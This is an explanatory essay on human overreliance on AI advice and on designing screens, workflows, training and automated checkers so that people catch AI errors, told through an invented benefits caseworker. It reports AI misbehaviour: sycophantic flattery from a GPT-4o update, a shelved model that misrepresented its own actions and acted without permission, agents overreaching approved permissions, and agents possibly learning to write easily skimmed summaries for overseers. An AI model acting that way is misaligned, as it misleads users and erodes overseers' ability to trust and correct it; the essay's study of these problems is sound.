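Surveys are much cheaper than experiments. Shen and Tamkin cite a survey by Gerlich that linked frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking, and one by Lee and colleagues in which office workers reported making less mental effort when they used AI. Neither can show that AI caused the difference, because people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. People can also misjudge their own thinking, as Shaw and Nave's overconfident participants did. But self-reports can be accurate. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the group without AI said they had learned more, and they also scored higher on the quiz.

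*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Kosmyna and colleagues, attracted far more attention. They recorded the brain's electrical activity while people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided, and those using ChatGPT showed the least engagement. This doesn't show that ChatGPT damaged anyone's ability to write, because people who let a chatbot do some of the writing have less to do. To show damage, researchers would have to take ChatGPT away. The team did this in a final session, but only 18 of the 54 participants took part, and half of those had been writing unaided before. Critics have also questioned how the team analysed the recordings. The study is a reason to run a larger withdrawal experiment, but until someone does, test scores are better evidence.

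### Keeping an AI system's bias

Ruth could also keep her skill but learn the assistant's mistakes. If it spends a year treating takings as income, she may start to do the same when she works alone.

Glickman and Sharot tested for this kind of absorbed bias by asking people whether the faces in a group looked more happy or more sad. People leaned slightly towards "sad", and an AI trained on their answers leaned further. New participants gave their own answer and then saw the AI's. Over time, the answers they gave before seeing the AI's also leaned further towards "sad". In another experiment, people saw AI-generated pictures of financial managers, most of them white men, and afterwards picked a white man as the likely manager more often.

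An earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute is closer to Ruth's situation. Volunteers classified images in a simulated medical task with an AI that made a systematic error, and they kept making the same error after the AI was gone. Writing habits may persist too. Ibrahim and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had written with a language model kept using similar phrasings without it.

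These experiments were short, so they don't show how long an absorbed bias lasts. They do suggest the office should check which claims Ruth gets wrong as well as how many. Her total might stay at 80 out of 100 if she got better at simple claims and worse at self-employed ones. The office should also compare her errors with the assistant's, because caseworkers who have absorbed its mistakes would make the same ones even when working unaided.

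### Skills people can afford to lose

Few sailors today could find their position by the stars, but this seldom matters because satellite navigation is more accurate and nearly always available. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly argue that losing speed at mental arithmetic does little harm, because calculators are very reliable, the skill is narrow and the errors are usually minor. They think language models are different, because they still make mistakes across many subjects and relying on them could weaken reasoning and judgement in general.

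The experiments don't yet show such a broad decline, since each tested the task people had just done with AI. A simpler reply is that people who have to check an AI system need the skill it replaces. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces this point to Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which operators lose the skills they need to step in when a machine fails.

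Ruth's results show why being able to check the assistant's advice matters more than being able to take over when it is down. Suppose the assistant is unavailable for 1% of claims, and her unaided accuracy has fallen from 80% to 70%. She would then make one extra wrong decision per thousand claims. But in her reliance test, she rejected wrong advice and kept her own right answer in 2 of 100 claims. If she lost that ability, she would make 20 extra wrong decisions per thousand. Wrong advice is also harder to notice than an outage. A sailor can see that a navigation screen has gone blank, but a wrong income figure looks the same as a right one.

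The reply doesn't apply to every part of the job. Ruth can let her mental arithmetic fade if she still knows that profit excludes fuel costs and notices when a figure looks too high. The argument also gets weaker as the assistant improves, because she has fewer errors to catch.

### Why long studies are hard to run

A long study needs a comparison group of people who don't use AI, and they are getting hard to find. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. The researchers then switched to a recruitment platform where they could check recordings of people's screens. If 30% of a comparison group secretly used AI and learned as little as the AI group, a true gap of 17 points would be measured as about 12. Over several years, cheating would be harder to detect, and people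 might have good reasons for it, such as keeping up at work.

Researchers could instead pay randomly chosen people to give up AI for a few months, as economists have done with Facebook. That would show whether people's unaided judgement recovers after they stop using AI, but not what it would have been like if they had never started.

Detecting small effects also requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each group. An effect of 0.45, as in Liu and colleagues' first experiment, requires about 80 people per group, while an effect of 0.1 requires 1,600. Fan expects effects of 0.1 to 0.2 in ordinary use and recommends samples in the thousands, partly because students in the same class tend to resemble one another.

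Models may also change during the study. If a developer replaces a model that gives answers with one that gives hints, the final scores will reflect both, so researchers should record which version each person used and when. Even then, neither model may still be in use by the time they publish, and a school can't use a five-year study to learn how this year's model will affect its pupils.

Different organisations hold the records that researchers need. AI companies have millions of conversations but don't know how their users perform without AI, while schools and employers have test results but not the conversations. Fan proposes linking these records for people who consent, with no penalty for refusing and no access for teachers who give grades. The tests also have to suit the purpose. In her reanalysis of 181 students' chats and marks, the students did better on assignments with AI than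 on exams without it, but the exams also differed in format, timing and importance, so she couldn't attribute the gap to AI.

Ruth's office can avoid some of these problems if it hasn't yet given everyone the assistant. It could choose at random which teams get the assistant first, and test every team without it on similar claims before the rollout and every few months afterwards. The comparison between teams would end when the last team got the assistant, but the office would still have a record of what each caseworker could do before using it, which it can't reconstruct later.

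## Designing the screen and the workflow so that people check

If Ruth and her colleagues accept too much wrong advice, the office can change their screens much sooner than it can replace the assistant. Most proposed changes add friction, meaning a deliberate step, delay or question that makes a person think before accepting AI output. Others change what the assistant shows along with its answer.

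*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions on AI advice. These are devices that prompt people to check, similar to the checklists and pauses before a final diagnosis that hospitals already used. In the experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

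When the AI recommended the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw the advice immediately and 48% of the time if they had one of the three forcing designs. The forcing designs raised the share of correct choices from 8% to 27%, but people without any AI got 49% of the same meals right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three designs did about equally well.

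Accuracy across all the meals was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). People did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%.

### Deciding first, waiting and asking

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see. If Ruth enters her own figure for Daniel's profit before the assistant shows its figure, she can compare the two, and the office has a record of her unaided judgement. But she has to do the whole calculation herself, which uses up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

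The benefit isn't reliable either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people.

A delay is easier to add, but it only helps if people use it to think about the case. A 30-second wait on each of forty claims would add 20 minutes to Ruth's day, and she would probably use each wait to open the next file.

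Showing AI advice only when people ask for it relies on them knowing when they need it. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people usually asked for the AI's bad advice even when wrong answers cost them money, so making people press a button to see advice gives them little protection when they don't know the answer.

The assistant could also withhold its advice on some claims. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that experts gradually lost interest in advice that came every time, but kept accepting useful advice if the AI sometimes gave none. Non-experts seemed to accept less advice after the AI abstained, though the difference was well within the margin of error. In the questions that measured acceptance, the recommended option was always a good one, so the study doesn't show whether abstaining helps people reject bad advice.

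### Why explanations can make things worse

Explaining the recommendation might help Ruth check it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on 308 people, using factual questions such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people agreed with the AI.

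| What the AI showed | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop for wrong answers.

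An explanation can expose a wrong answer only if it is worse than the explanation for a right one, but language models can argue fluently for either. The researchers got their wrong explanations by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. Three of the twelve explanations contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

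Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely examine each explanation and instead treat its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less work than solving the task. A paragraph on why Daniel's income of £1,600 exceeds the limit doesn't save Ruth any work, because she would still have to go through his bank statements. A line reading "takings £1,600, costs deducted £0" would show her the mistake in seconds.

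Feedback doesn't necessarily stop people from following an AI's wrong predictions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted outcomes such as whether a student would pass a course, and were told after each choice whether they were right. They followed GPT-4o's predictions more often when it gave a neutral explanation, but they were no more accurate, apparently because many of the extra predictions they followed were wrong. More persuasive explanations didn't improve accuracy either.

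Explanations aren't always harmful. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that analyses written by a language model made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that explanations helped people on law-school reasoning questions whether the advice was right or wrong, although one of its analyses rests on only 27 people. The task may explain this result, since a reader can check a logical argument on the page but needs outside information to check a factual claim.

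Another approach is to give only part of the explanation. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) gave some people advice that stopped short of the answer. For example, when people had to estimate the number of jelly beans in a picture, the advice left out the last step of the calculation. People tended to rely less on this kind of advice, whether it was good or bad. In another experiment, cited by *AI Watchdog*, partial solutions protected people from wrong answers better than no explanation did, but complete solutions protected them better still. Whether people can check the material probably matters more than whether it is complete.

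### Showing how sure the AI is

If the assistant marked its doubtful statements, Ruth would know which ones to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested ways of showing uncertainty with 192 people and eight hard medical questions, four of which the AI answered wrongly. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, a second saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw the uncertain words shaded red.

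None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Scores for each step made people less likely to search the web and less likely to open the AI's links (32% of the time, compared with 56% with no uncertainty display). People seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking.

The shading is based on one minus the probability that the model gave each word, so it can mark harmless words and miss errors. A model may split its probability between "refuse" and "reject", a choice that hardly matters here, and give a high probability to a false number. Ruth could then assume that the unshaded number is correct. Scores that a model gives itself have a similar problem, because models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

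Uncertainty displays can work under better conditions. Marusich and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, in which showing a conventional prediction system's uncertainty improved people's decisions. Wording may also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. Before showing Ruth any confidence score, the office should use old claims to check whether the assistant was right about 90% of the time when it said it was 90% sure.

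### Arguing both sides and asking for reasons

The assistant could also give Ruth the best case against its own recommendation. If the recommendation relies on Daniel's takings exceeding the limit, the assistant might point out that nobody has deducted his fuel. She would then have a specific point to settle.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that hearing a debate made human judges significantly more accurate and corrected far more beliefs than it reversed. Advice from one side made them more confident but no more accurate. This is promising, but Ruth has to read twice as much, and when the recommendation is right she also gets a well-written case for the wrong decision. Both debaters may also miss the same evidence, such as fuel receipts that neither has seen. In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) make a theoretical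 proposal to use different AI models as devil's advocates. They warn that very similar models tend to agree with one another.

Reminders to verify are the easiest measure to add. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested three measures: a reminder to check the advice and adapt it to the problem, shading on uncertain words, and leaving out the final answer. On law-school questions, only the reminder significantly improved the balance between accepting good advice and accepting bad advice. None of the three significantly improved accuracy, and each person answered only four questions. People may also stop noticing a reminder they see every day.

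Asking people to write down their reasons has produced the best result so far. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), 129 students received eight AI suggestions for improving their own research proposals. Four of the suggestions were deliberately flawed, for example by citing an invented theory. All the students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and half also had to write a short reason each time. Those who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the other students. They also accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81%, but that difference could easily be chance. Their d′ score, which measures how well they told good advice from bad, was about 1.3, compared with 0.5 for the others.

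All of the students saw a notice that AI can make mistakes, so the notice alone did not stop the second group from accepting most of the bad advice. Among students who didn't simply accept everything, those who had to write reasons took a median of about five minutes, compared with two for those who didn't. Many of the reasons were shallow, such as "it's reasonable", and some students rejected every flawed suggestion with the same phrase. The students did this exercise once, in class, so the result doesn't show what they would write on the fortieth claim of the day. A specific question, such as "Which costs has the assistant deducted?", would be harder to answer with a stock phrase. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that people are better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompt them to reason about an AI's answer.

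### When friction adds errors

The office can estimate whether friction is worth adding before it buys any software. Suppose, with invented figures, that the caseworkers have 1,000 claims under a new housing rule. They would get 46% right on their own, and the assistant is wrong on 100 of the claims. An extra confirmation step cuts their acceptance of wrong advice from 80% to 60%, and of right advice from 93% to 88%.

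The caseworkers now reject 20 more of the wrong recommendations. They use their own judgement instead, which is right 46% of the time, so they avoid about 9 errors. But they also reject 45 more of the correct recommendations (5% of 900), and their own judgement is wrong on 54% of those, which adds about 24 errors. The total rises from 125 errors to 140.

The step had four times as much effect on wrong advice as on right advice, and it even raised sensitivity from 0.63 to 0.92. It still did harm, because right recommendations were nine times as common. In general, friction reduces errors when:

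w × a × fall in acceptance of wrong advice > (1 − w) × (1 − a) × fall in acceptance of right advice

Here w is the share of recommendations that are wrong and a is people's accuracy alone. With the same two falls in acceptance, the step helps people who are right 46% of the time alone only if the assistant is wrong on more than 23% of claims. If the assistant is wrong on 10%, the step helps only people who are right more than 69% of the time alone. The formula assumes that people are as accurate as usual on the claims where they reject the advice, which may not be true.

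Friction therefore has to help people tell right advice from wrong. With Tao's students, written reasons cut acceptance of wrong advice by 24 points without reducing acceptance of right advice. Friction that worked as well would prevent about 11 errors in the 1,000 claims and add none.

The office can also limit the step to doubtful claims. Suppose it can pick out 200 claims that include 70 of the 100 with wrong recommendations. The table compares the results, including those for caseworkers who would get 80% of claims right on their own.

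| Claims with the extra step | Accuracy alone | Errors avoided | Errors added | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 46% | 9 | 24 | 15 more |
| 200 doubtful claims | 46% | 6 | 4 | About 3 fewer |
| All 1,000 | 80% | 16 | 9 | 7 fewer |
| 200 doubtful claims | 80% | 11 | 1 | 10 fewer |

If the step takes two minutes, limiting it to doubtful claims also cuts the total time from 33 hours to about 7. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions "selective frictions" as one way to encourage appropriate use of language models.

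The office can use its own records to find the doubtful claims, and shouldn't rely only on the assistant's stated confidence. The records may show, for example, that the assistant does badly with self-employed people or when documents are missing. Ruth may treat every unmarked claim as safe, so the office should also add the step to a few claims picked at random.

### Dislike, habit and who benefits

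Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found no intervention that consistently worked best. Interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

Measures that work may still be unpopular. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). People who liked or trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a satisfaction survey could lead the office to pick the least protective screen. People who hate a step will find a way around it, which is a reason to explain the step to staff and use it sparingly.

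Habit is a more serious problem, because most of these experiments lasted one session. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites older research showing that people accept familiar-looking consent boxes without much thought. Ruth may learn to click through confirmations in the same way. Changing the question to suit the claim should slow this down, but researchers need to test it over months.

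Friction may also give the most help to the people who need it least. Buçinca and colleagues compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who don't. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the more reflective group, but only from 3% to 6% in the other, which could be chance. Less reflective people did benefit on the easier part of the task, finding the right ingredient, where they gained 17 points and the more reflective group gained 21. In the psychiatric study, forcing also failed most clearly among less reflective people. An office should therefore look at results for different groups of staff as well as the average.

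### Supervising AI agents

If the assistant became an agent that could request documents, update Daniel's record and send letters by itself, and it asked Ruth to approve six steps on each of forty claims a day, she would face 240 prompts daily. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that this kind of oversight wears down the attention it depends on.

As the supervisor, Ruth wants the claim finished, but she also has to judge whether each step is correct and safe, remember what the agent has done and predict what it will do next. The agent produces plans, records and messages faster than she can read them. Most prompts are routine, so she gets used to approving them and finds it hard to switch to careful thought when an unusual one arrives. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train agents on these approvals, the agents could learn to write confident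 summaries that are easy to skim.

Several studies suggest that approval prompts are a weak safeguard. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed actions one at a time approved 40% of those that went beyond what the agent should have done. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. Incident reports can't be used to estimate how often approval fails.

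Ruth's record of approvals is therefore poor evidence that she agrees with the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity recognise approval fatigue as a central weakness.

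Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of supports:

- Friction at important moments, such as asking what evidence would change the supervisor's mind.
- Better decision design, with limits on what the agent may do alone and related actions grouped for review.
- Monitoring for signs of fatigue, such as faster approvals, fewer questions or missed errors that the office has planted.
- Training and regular practice without AI.
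- Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks.
- Roles that give supervisors the necessary expertise and don't reward them for approving as much as possible.

Breaks and rotation don't depend on people noticing that they are tired. Monitoring is riskier because managers could also use the data to judge staff, who might then click more slowly without reading more carefully.

The list draws on research into automation and includes some new ideas, but Mitchell and colleagues haven't tested it on people who supervise agents. Setting limits for an agent in advance already looks harder than it sounds. Among the first 94 participants in the experiment on permission policies, those who wrote their own rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action. Ruth's office should therefore have specialists write and test the limits rather than leave this to each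 caseworker.

Mitchell and colleagues question the expectation that supervisors will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine gives people a document to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while its plan is still running. Better explanations and records will help, but less than some people expect, because supervisors still have to read them when they are tired.

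For Daniel's claim, the agent could gather documents and prepare changes without interrupting Ruth, then show her the original figures, the proposed changes and the letter together. She would have 40 reviews a day instead of 240 prompts, and the agent would do nothing irreversible before she had looked. Grouping also helps her judge actions that are harmless alone but could do harm together. For example, she can't judge a request to attach a file until she sees whose bank statements it contains and who will receive it.

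The number of reviews could also depend on how busy the supervisor is. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. The paper proposes a system for submarine crews that would estimate workload from data the vessel already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby ships. When the crew was busy, the system would show them fewer low-value alerts. It would keep the hidden alerts for later audit and still send people some routine cases so that they stayed in practice. Nobody has yet shown that such data predict how well people review alerts. A benefits office could start by counting the claims in each caseworker's queue.

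### Choosing a measure

The office should start with how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could reverse it. It then has to consider how much time people have and how well they would decide alone.

| Situation | What to try |
|---|---|
| A mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse | No extra step; links to sources and occasional checks afterwards |
| High stakes, enough time, skilled user | A first answer before the advice on doubtful claims, and a written reason for the final decision |
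| High stakes, enough time, user new to the task | The assistant's working and sources, arguments for both sides, and a skilled colleague for doubtful claims |
| High stakes, little time | One specific question before the irreversible step, and a way to postpone the decision |
| An agent taking many small actions | Tested limits, grouped reviews and a stop before anything irreversible |

Caseworkers' skill matters most when the office is considering adding a step everywhere. Ruth can use her experience when she rejects the assistant's advice about a driver's income, but a new colleague who rejects the same advice may replace it with a worse answer, and needs someone to ask. The office should try any new step on some of its caseworkers first, measure how often they follow the assistant when it is right and when it is wrong, and test them again once they are used to the step.

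## Changing the model and adding automated checks

Every step the office adds to Ruth's screen uses some of her attention, and by the fortieth claim of the day she has little left. The developer can reduce how much depends on her by changing the assistant so that it makes fewer errors, agrees with her less readily and indicates when its answer is uncertain. The office can also run a second system that checks each recommendation for errors before she reads it.

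### Training a model to agree less

Chatbots learn to flatter from people's ratings, so developers can start by changing what they ask the raters. Asking "Which reply do you prefer?" encourages raters to reward agreement. Developers could instead ask which reply leaves the user with the more accurate picture, and give raters time to check. In the invented example where 60 of 100 raters preferred the reply that took Ruth's side against her manager, ideal training made the chatbot take her side 98% of the time. If the new question changed the minds of 15 of those 60, the same calculation shows the chatbot would take her side 12% of the time. Training magnifies small majorities in either direction, so rewording the question can change the chatbot's behaviour much more than it changes the ratings.

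Developers can also use synthetic data, meaning training examples they write or generate for the purpose. Daniel's file might appear twice, once with a caseworker's note that he seems to be hiding work and once with a note that he seems honest. The target answer is the same profit calculation both times, so the model learns that the user's opinion doesn't predict the right answer. Pairs like this are also a good test, because an assistant that changes its recommendation when only the caseworker's hunch has changed is being sycophantic. The method needs a known right answer, so it works better for benefit claims than for quarrels.

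Training a model to disagree would be a mistake, because the model would still choose what evidence to show based on the user's opinion. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, fewer people found the rule when the chatbot chose examples to contradict their guess than when it chose examples at random.

A third option is to reward advice for how it turns out instead of how users feel about it at the time. This ought to penalise flattery that ends badly, but only if the developer can observe the relevant outcomes. An assistant rewarded for decisions that nobody appeals would learn to recommend approval, because claimants don't appeal against approvals. Asking users weeks later whether they stand by a decision could also miss bad outcomes, since most Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs expressed no regret. The office could have senior staff decide a random sample of claims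 again from the original documents, though that would be slow and expensive.

The experiments on sycophancy suggest that people judge better with a franker chatbot, but they don't show what else changes when a developer retrains a product. One hint comes from 29 October 2026, when OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on the harder questions from 27.2 to 22.8.

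On a mental health test, the score fell from 51.7 to 48.7. The new score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old score was equally uncertain, the drop is about 2.2 standard errors of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But OpenAI changed length and tone together, so outsiders can't tell whether length, tone or something else caused the drop. According to Infobae, the announcement also gave no comparative results for flattery.

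### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure with sycophancy began with several changes that each looked like an improvement. The company started releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. One user wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

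OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that the chatbot's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases.

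Adding a small signal that is useful in most conversations can reverse a model's behaviour wherever honesty and approval conflict. As an invented example, suppose the existing signals score a frank reply 0.1 higher than a flattering one. Under the training formula used earlier, with even starting odds and a β of 0.1, the model flatters 27% of the time. If a new signal scores the flattering reply 0.2 higher, that reply leads by 0.1 overall and the model flatters 73% of the time.

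Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI didn't require a test for sycophancy before a launch. It gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. This kind of trial can't detect sycophancy because it measures whether users like the model, and a flattering model does well on that measure. Adding more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

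By Sunday the company could see the problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the user trial looks good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first and to announce even minor ones.

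These changes are sensible because they address the cause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company already had a written rule against sycophancy, so another rule would have achieved little. *SpecEval* (2025), which examines how far models follow their developers' written rules, notes that OpenAI disclosed little more about how it tests behaviour. The rollback removed only the worst version of GPT-4o. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

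### Training a model to admit uncertainty

Many tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model trained to do well on them should always guess. A developer can change this by taking away k points for each wrong answer and giving none for "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is p, answering pays only when:

p − k × (1 − p) > 0, which means p > k ÷ (1 + k)

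With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With k = 1, the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues offered people the same stakes in their film experiments, and most people answered anyway once they had AI advice. If wrongly refusing Daniel's claim does ten times as much harm as rightly refusing it does good, k is 10 and the assistant should recommend refusal only when it is more than 91% sure.

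A developer can also train the model to say how sure it is. One method penalises the model by the square of the gap between its stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose the model is right on 70% of claims of some type. If it says 70% each time, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it says 100% each time, its average penalty is 0.30. Stating the true rate gives the lowest average penalty, whatever that rate is. A model whose stated confidence matches how often it is right is called well calibrated.

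A perfectly calibrated assistant may still not help Ruth choose which claims to check. For example, it could say "90% sure" about each of 1,000 claims and be right on 900. Another assistant, also right on 900, might say 97% on 800 claims and 62% on the other 200, and be right at those rates. In that case, 76 of its 100 errors are among the 200 doubtful claims. The office should ask a supplier for figures on both calibration and how well the assistant's confidence separates right claims from wrong ones.

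A well-calibrated score doesn't guarantee better decisions either, since people often misuse the scores they see. Declining to answer may work better because Ruth then has no answer to accept. In the film experiments, people accepted the AI's wrong answers in place of what they already knew. If the AI had declined those questions, they would probably have been about as accurate as people without AI. Nobody tested this, and some people might have taken the AI's refusal as a sign that the question was impossible to answer.

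Users also complain about caution. A March 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends as an improvement. It may well have been one, because a warning on every answer, like "90% sure" on every claim, doesn't help users tell which ones to doubt. But a developer that cuts caveats because users dislike them needs to check that it has kept the ones attached to wrong answers.

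### Written rules and tests before release

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. In the version from a year earlier, OpenAI (2025) committed to not letting anyone use its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found this commitment unchanged. Under the new version, users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one merely because they seem to want it (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). For example, a user who has told ChatGPT that they are a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments when they ask about a Supreme Court decision (Clubic, *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*).

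Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which relies more on character and judgement. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reasoning, and allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. It also suggests a test: if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

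The disclosure test works well when applied to the identity check for Daniel. An assistant could openly say that it recommends the check because the surnames don't match, but it could hardly admit that it mentioned Ruth's conscience to make her feel guilty. The test can miss a chatbot that overwhelms someone with plausible claims, because the chatbot could disclose that method openly.

An office that buys its assistant from a supplier also needs to know whose instructions take priority. Under the Model Spec, a company that builds a product on OpenAI's model counts as the developer, and its instructions outrank the user's. The ban on manipulation limits what the supplier may tell the model to do, but it doesn't clearly rule out an undisclosed instruction to recommend the supplier's own identity check, so the office should ask to see the system prompt.

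Neither company claims full success. Anthropic warns on its *Claude's Constitution* page that Claude may not always behave as intended, and promises to report the differences in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. In March 2026 OpenAI measured how well its models followed the Model Spec, and its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. A buyer can't tell from these overall scores how well the models did on manipulation.

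System cards don't reliably fill the gap. The safety, health and alignment chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have headings for deceiving users about coding work, a broken search tool and mental health conversations with simulated users, but none for sycophancy or manipulation. DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro is closer to what a buyer needs, because it gives both the share of replies with manipulative cues and what people did afterwards.

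Failed safety tests can now stop a launch. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of a model that obscured or misrepresented its own actions to users more often than earlier models did. The model also acted without permission. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, despite some testers' doubts. But lying about completed work is easier to test for than flattery, because testers can compare the model's report with what it did.

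### A second system that checks the first

The simplest automated check is software that flags manipulative language, but it raises many false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose 1% of replies are manipulative, and the software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 replies, it flags 90 manipulative ones and 198 harmless ones, so less than a third of its flags are correct. Removing the flagged wording may not protect people's decisions. In DeepMind's policy task, Gemini influenced people about as much when it used far fewer manipulative cues.

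A fact-checking model compares claims with sources. There is better evidence that this kind of correction helps people, because in one experiment a rebuttal undid the effect of GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracy theories. But the researchers knew which theories to rebut, whereas Ruth's checker would have to find the error first. It should compare the summary with Daniel's bank statements, because it can't detect missing costs from the summary alone.

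The checker may also share the assistant's mistakes, especially if both use the same model or the same false page about housing rules. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 100 claims and an independent checker would flag 80 of them. If the checker makes the same mistake as the assistant on half of the claims, it will flag only 40. Ruth may also start to treat a claim without a flag as safe. The table assumes that she accepts 80% of wrong recommendations without a checker, and that with one she accepts 30% of those it flags and 95% of those it doesn't. All of these rates are invented.

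| Errors flagged, out of 100 | Errors Ruth accepts |
|---|---|
| No checker | 80 |
| 80 | 43 |
| 40 | 69 |
| 20 | 82 |

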